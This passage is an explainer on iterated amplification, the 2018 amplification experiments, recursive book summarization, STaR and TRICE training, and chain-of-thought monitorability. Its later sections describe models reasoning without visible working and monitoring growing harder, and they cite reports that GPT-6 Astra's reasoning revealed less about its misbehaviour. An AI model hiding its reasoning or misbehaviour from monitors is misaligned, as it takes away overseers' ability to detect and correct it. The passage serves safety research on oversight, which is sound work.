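This approach works because a long document has an obvious way to get smaller, which Hugh's questions lack. "Should the town build a second bridge?" is only a few words long, and a subquestion about the bridge's cost may be just as long. To prove that such a tree halts, a programmer would need another quantity that shrinks from each question to its subquestions. A budget shrinks by definition, but it can run out before the copies have finished thinking.

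## Training a model on what the program produces

A cascade runs its whole tree of calls every time someone asks it a question, and the run does not update the model. Christiano's iterated amplification instead trains a model to give the tree's answers directly. If the training succeeds, one call to the final model gives roughly the answer a deep tree would have given.

### The amplification loop

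*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) writes Amp(M) for the procedure in which a person answers a question with access to a model M. Imitative amplification, the simplest version of Christiano's proposal, repeatedly trains M to imitate Amp(M). For Hugh, the loop would go like this:

1. Hugh answers a set of questions alone, and a model M₀ learns to predict his answers.
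2. Hugh answers more questions, this time putting subquestions to M₀.
3. A new model, M₁, learns to predict Hugh's final answer from the question alone, without seeing the subquestions.
4. M₁ replaces M₀ as Hugh's helper, and the process returns to step 2.

M₀ imitates a tree of depth 0, M₁ a tree of depth 1, and so on. A model M that reproduced Amp(M) perfectly would satisfy the HCH equation.

The loop never builds the deep tree. If every question has five subquestions, a tree of depth 10 has more than 12 million nodes, and an eleventh level would multiply that by about five. Suppose the loop uses 10,000 questions per round. After the first round, reaching depth 10 takes another 100,000 answers from Hugh and 500,000 model calls. An eleventh level adds only 10,000 answers and 50,000 calls. The work of training therefore grows in proportion to the depth, and the finished model answers each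 question in one call.

In exchange, the model has to work out in one call what the person and several helpers worked out together, and there is no guarantee that it can do this for every question.

### The 2018 experiments

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) tested the loop on five algorithmic tasks. The learner, X, was a small transformer (the type of neural network behind modern language models) with a vocabulary of 10 to 30 symbols. In each task, X received a large set of facts, such as the connections in a network, and had to answer questions about them.

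A hand-written algorithm replaced the person. It could not see all the facts at once, but it could look up single facts, and those lookups were always correct. It asked X the remaining subquestions, and X's answers were random at first.

One task was to find where an item ends up after k applications of a permutation, a rule that sends each of 64 items to a different place in the list. For k = 13, the algorithm asked X where the item would be after 6 applications, asked where an item starting from that place would be after another 6, and looked up the last step itself. X answered each subquestion without splitting it further. For k = 2 or 3, the algorithm needed only lookups, so X could learn those cases first. The algorithm could then use X's answers to those cases to solve k = 4 to 7, and after five such levels X could handle every k up to 63.

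To spare the expert, Christiano and colleagues also trained a second model to predict which subquestions the algorithm would ask and how it would combine the answers. This predictor, with X's help, then produced most of the training data. The number of times they had to call the algorithm itself was modest:

| Task | Question | Calls to the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable defined through other variables? | 6,000 |
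| Permutation | Where is an item after k applications of the rule? | 7,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all inputs that fit a pattern? | 10,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group that contains this point? | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from one point to another? | 24,000 |

X learned all five tasks without being given the correct answers. A comparison model of the same kind was trained on the correct answers, which took tens of millions of examples. X needed at most modestly more training steps than the comparison model and about twice as much computation per question.

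The loop avoids the exponential computation a tree requires, but errors can still multiply from level to level. If X copies its targets with 99% accuracy and each question needs two correct subanswers, X's accuracy is 99% at the first level, 97% at the second and 73% at the fifth. If X copied with 99.9% accuracy, it would still be 97% accurate at the fifth level. Christiano and colleagues observed a milder form of this pattern. X was always less accurate than the system it imitated, and that system was slightly less accurate at each level than X was at the level below.

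The shortest-path task is especially relevant to HCH, because its decomposition is circular. To find the first step on the route from x to y, the algorithm asks X for the first step on the route from x to y. It then gets a second suggestion, either by asking X again or by picking a random neighbour of x. If both suggestions are neighbours of x, it asks X how far each is from the destination and returns the closer one. (The printed version measures the distance from the first suggestion instead, which must be a slip.)

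An ordinary recursive program with this rule would call itself forever. In the loop, X returns its current guess immediately, and the comparison tends to improve the next guess slightly. Training can therefore work on circular questions, where the HCH equation may have both good and bad solutions. In this task, lookups of real connections gave the process reliable information to start from. Hugh has no similar way to test most claims about the bridge.

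Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that replacing the person with an algorithm leaves the hardest question open, which is whether people can break up interesting real tasks. They argue that this requirement is weaker than it sounds, because the decomposition doesn't need to be efficient. If ten copies of X working together do 10% better than one copy, their answers are still worth learning from. But training also has to preserve enough of that gain. If the new model loses a tenth of the team's ability, it has 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 of the old model's ability, so the loop produces no improvement.

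The trained model also doesn't keep the decomposition and may solve the problem in a completely different way. Christiano and colleagues count this as an advantage, since working on the pieces separately can be much less efficient than considering the problem as a whole. The disadvantage is that the model's answer comes without a tree of subquestions to inspect. A person can still run one step of amplification on the same question and compare the results. *An overview of 11 proposals* describes a version of the method in which Amp(M) also examines M from time to time during training.

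### Summarizing whole books

An OpenAI team that Christiano and Jan Leike managed ran an early test of these ideas on a language model. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned GPT-3 to summarize entire novels, although the model could read only 2,048 tokens at once.

A fixed algorithm cut each book into sections. The model summarized every section, then summarized groups of those summaries, and continued until it had one summary of the whole book. Books of several hundred thousand words took three levels of recursion below the final summary. Since later passages make little sense without earlier ones, the model also received as many preceding summaries from the same level as would fit.

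People first wrote example summaries for GPT-3 to imitate, then compared pairs of its summaries. A reward model learned from these comparisons to predict which summary people would prefer, and reinforcement learning trained GPT-3 to write summaries that the reward model scored highly. For the upper levels, people judged a summary against the shorter summaries it was based on, so they never had to read the book. Collecting the same data from people who had read the whole book would have cost over 50 times as much per example.

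One model handled all levels, which worked better than separate models for the first two levels. It could summarize whole books after training on only the opening part of each, about 10 to 13 sections and the summary that combined them. Because training changed the summaries that the upper levels received, Wu and colleagues trained the lowest level first. They found that extra training there usually also improved the level above.

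About 5% of the book summaries matched the quality of human-written ones. The rest usually contained important events but often left out other important details or missed the broader context. The method of judging may have contributed to this, because someone who sees only the summaries can't tell when a section summary omits a clue that matters 200 pages later.

The project used amplification to help people supervise the model but left out the step that compresses the tree, so the finished model still runs the whole tree for every book, as a cascade would. The model never chooses how to split the text, so Wu and colleagues trained it only to answer.

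### STaR and TRICE

Methods for training cascades start from questions with known answers. One example that Dohan and colleagues describe is the Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR), which Zelikman and colleagues proposed in 2022. It uses a small set of questions with written reasoning and a much larger set with only the final answers. After training on the small set, the model samples reasoning for the questions in the larger set. STaR keeps the reasoning that leads to the known answer, trains the model on it, and repeats the process with the improved model.

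Dohan and colleagues interpret this as a rough form of expectation-maximization (EM), a standard method for fitting a model with hidden variables. EM alternates between two steps. The first fills in the hidden values, given the data and the current model, and the second refits the model to the completed data. Here the hidden value is the thought T, and the first step should draw it from

p(T | Q, A) = p(T | Q) · p(A | Q, T) / p(A | Q)

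STaR uses rejection sampling to draw from the chain-of-thought cascade conditioned on the right answer. In the example of Ana's pens, the model reached the correct answer, 15, in 45% of runs. Of these runs, 53% used the thought about taking home 5 packs, and 47% used the one that added the free pack to 12 pens. If the model learned to write the two thoughts in exactly these proportions, and nothing else changed, it would answer "15" about 75% of the time.

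Rejection sampling yields no training data for a question the model never answers correctly. For such questions, STaR gives the model the right answer and prompts it for reasoning that leads to it. That reasoning can be used for training, but it may justify the answer without showing how to find it.

Hard questions are also a problem for the training itself. Suppose the model gets one attempt at each question per round. A question that it solves 45% of the time then enters the training data 45 times as often as one it solves 1% of the time, so most of the training goes to questions the model can already answer. To raise the average log-probability of the right answers, each question should count equally:

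∇ log p(A | Q) = Σ_T p(T | Q, A) · ∇ log p(A, T | Q)

∇ is the direction of change in the model's parameters that increases a quantity fastest. The formula gives the direction for the answer as an average over the thoughts that could have led to it, each weighted by its probability given the answer.

In 2023, Phan, Hoffman and colleagues introduced a method called TRICE to estimate this average. It stores one successful thought for each question. In each round, the model samples a new thought, which replaces the stored one if it reaches the right answer. Otherwise the stored thought stays, so a hard question still contributes when every recent attempt has failed. If the model's parameters stopped changing, the stored thoughts would eventually follow p(T | Q, A) exactly. TRICE also uses the failed thoughts to reduce the noise in its estimates. On GSM8K and a set of difficult tasks from BIG-bench,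 it typically improved accuracy more than STaR did.

Training can play much the same role for a cascade as distillation does for amplification. Conditioning by rejection can take a thousand runs to produce one accepted chain of reasoning. Dohan and colleagues suggest training the language model to "fill in the blanks", so that it produces likely values for the hidden strings. Most of the search would then happen during training instead of every time someone asks a question.

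### Rewarding answers or copying a process

STaR and TRICE judge a thought by the answer it reaches. Suppose the model writes that Ana's 4 packs hold 12 pens and that she then finds 3 more on the floor. Both methods would train on this thought despite its faulty reasoning, because it reaches the correct answer, 15. A verifier could also judge the reasoning, but it would need training too, and someone would have to decide what counts as valid reasoning.

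Amplification has the opposite weakness. It trains the model to imitate the answer Hugh reaches with help, whether or not that answer is correct. If Hugh and his helpers all forget to ask about the riverbed, the next model learns to leave it out. A method like STaR would penalize the omission if the training data included bridges whose final cost was known. With that data, the model might even learn a better way to estimate costs than any Hugh would have thought of.

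No such data exists for many questions that matter to HCH. Whether the town should build the bridge, for example, depends on how much its people value shorter journeys, quiet streets and lower taxes. Christiano and colleagues make the same distinction when they compare amplification, their method, with expert iteration, the approach behind the game-playing system AlphaZero. In expert iteration, a network learns to imitate the better moves that a search finds, but the rules of the game determine who won. In amplification, the only standard is how the person splits the question and combines the answers.

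Amplification therefore depends on Hugh following a procedure he would endorse on reflection. It also depends on the model learning to answer as that procedure would, including on questions outside the training data. The 2018 experiments couldn't test either condition with a person, because an algorithm split the questions.

### Reasoning inside a single call

By 2026, rewarding correct answers had become a standard way to train reasoning models. According to *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), developers commonly start by fine-tuning a model on long examples of reasoning, then apply reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this stage, the model writes out its reasoning, a program checks the result, and training makes successful reasoning more likely. Like STaR, this method works best where a result can be checked, and many real questions have answers that can't be.

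A model trained in this way can split a problem, try an approach, check it and start again in one call. In 2022 a programmer would have written several calls and a loop to get the same behaviour, so some hand-written programs are now less useful. In Grand and colleagues' writing tests, for example, the reasoning model o1 did better without a program than a small model did with programs written by GPT-4o. But Recursive Language Models showed that programs can still help with tasks such as reading very long texts.

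In a cascade, each step leaves its own string in the trace. When the reasoning takes place in one call, the trace contains only the steps the model writes out. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) described monitoring such reasoning as a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety. The evidence since then mostly suggests that less of this reasoning is visible.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before their release. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. One test measures how hard a maths problem a model can solve without writing any working. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings by 凤凰网科技, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would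 take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models.

That is a large jump compared with the earlier trend. Ward, Gould and Woodruff found in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the length of tasks that models can complete without written reasoning had doubled roughly every year. At that rate, going from 6 to 40 minutes would take nearly three years. The comparison is only approximate because the two figures come from different tests.

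Better language modelling seems to be one cause. The OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) found that models with lower perplexity after their initial training are better at solving problems without written reasoning. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so developers routinely try to reduce it. Some changes to a model's architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can also make a model better at controlling the content of its written reasoning. The researchers call these abilities imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor, but expect monitoring to become harder as models improve.

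draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the link with perplexity. The post also cites a press report that GPT-6 Astra uses a looped transformer, a design that runs text through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more work before it writes each token. OpenAI's own tests found that Astra's reasoning contained less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than that of earlier models, according to the system card quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*.

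### What unseen reasoning does to readable steps

Chain of thought is useful to a reader of the trace only if the answer depends on the thought. In the pen example, conditioning on a favourable verdict raised the probability of "15" from 0.45 to 0.69, because different thoughts led to different answers. Suppose a stronger model works out the answer before it writes anything, and gives "15" with probability 0.95 after any of the three thoughts. Conditioning on the verdict then leaves the probability at 0.95. This does no harm when the answer is right, but a verifier that read only the thought couldn't correct a wrong answer reached in the same way. The program would still define a valid distribution, but the thought wouldn't explain the answer.

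Splitting the work across calls still keeps the mayor's opinion out of the call that estimates the price of steel, but each call can now do more work without showing its intermediate results. A 40-minute problem would need a chain of at least three of Ought's 15-minute workers, with two sets of notes passed between them. GPT-6 Astra can solve some maths problems of that length in one call, without leaving notes. A programmer could make the intermediate results visible again by using much smaller subquestions, but this might reduce accuracy, as factored decomposition did in Anthropic's tests.

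The trend changes less for amplification, because the finished model was never expected to work in readable steps. The argument for its safety depends on what the model imitated during training. But if the helpers in each round are language models that do a lot of unseen reasoning, Hugh can read their answers and still not know how they reached them. He has to judge the answers in other ways, such as asking for evidence that he or another helper can check.

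Written reasoning is still informative. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that leading models were generally, though not perfectly, monitorable in its tests. Monitors that read the reasoning did better than those that saw only the model's actions, and longer reasoning was typically easier to monitor.

Training can also make a model's reasoning easier to monitor. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. They measure this by mutual information, which is zero when knowing the thought doesn't help to predict the answer, as with the stronger model in the pen example. They tested the method on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, each for a different reason, and monitoring improved in all three. The reward requires no labels and no judgment of whether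 the reasoning is good. A model could therefore score well by writing "the mayor wants a low figure, so I will give one" before a low cost estimate, but Hugh would at least know to reject the estimate.
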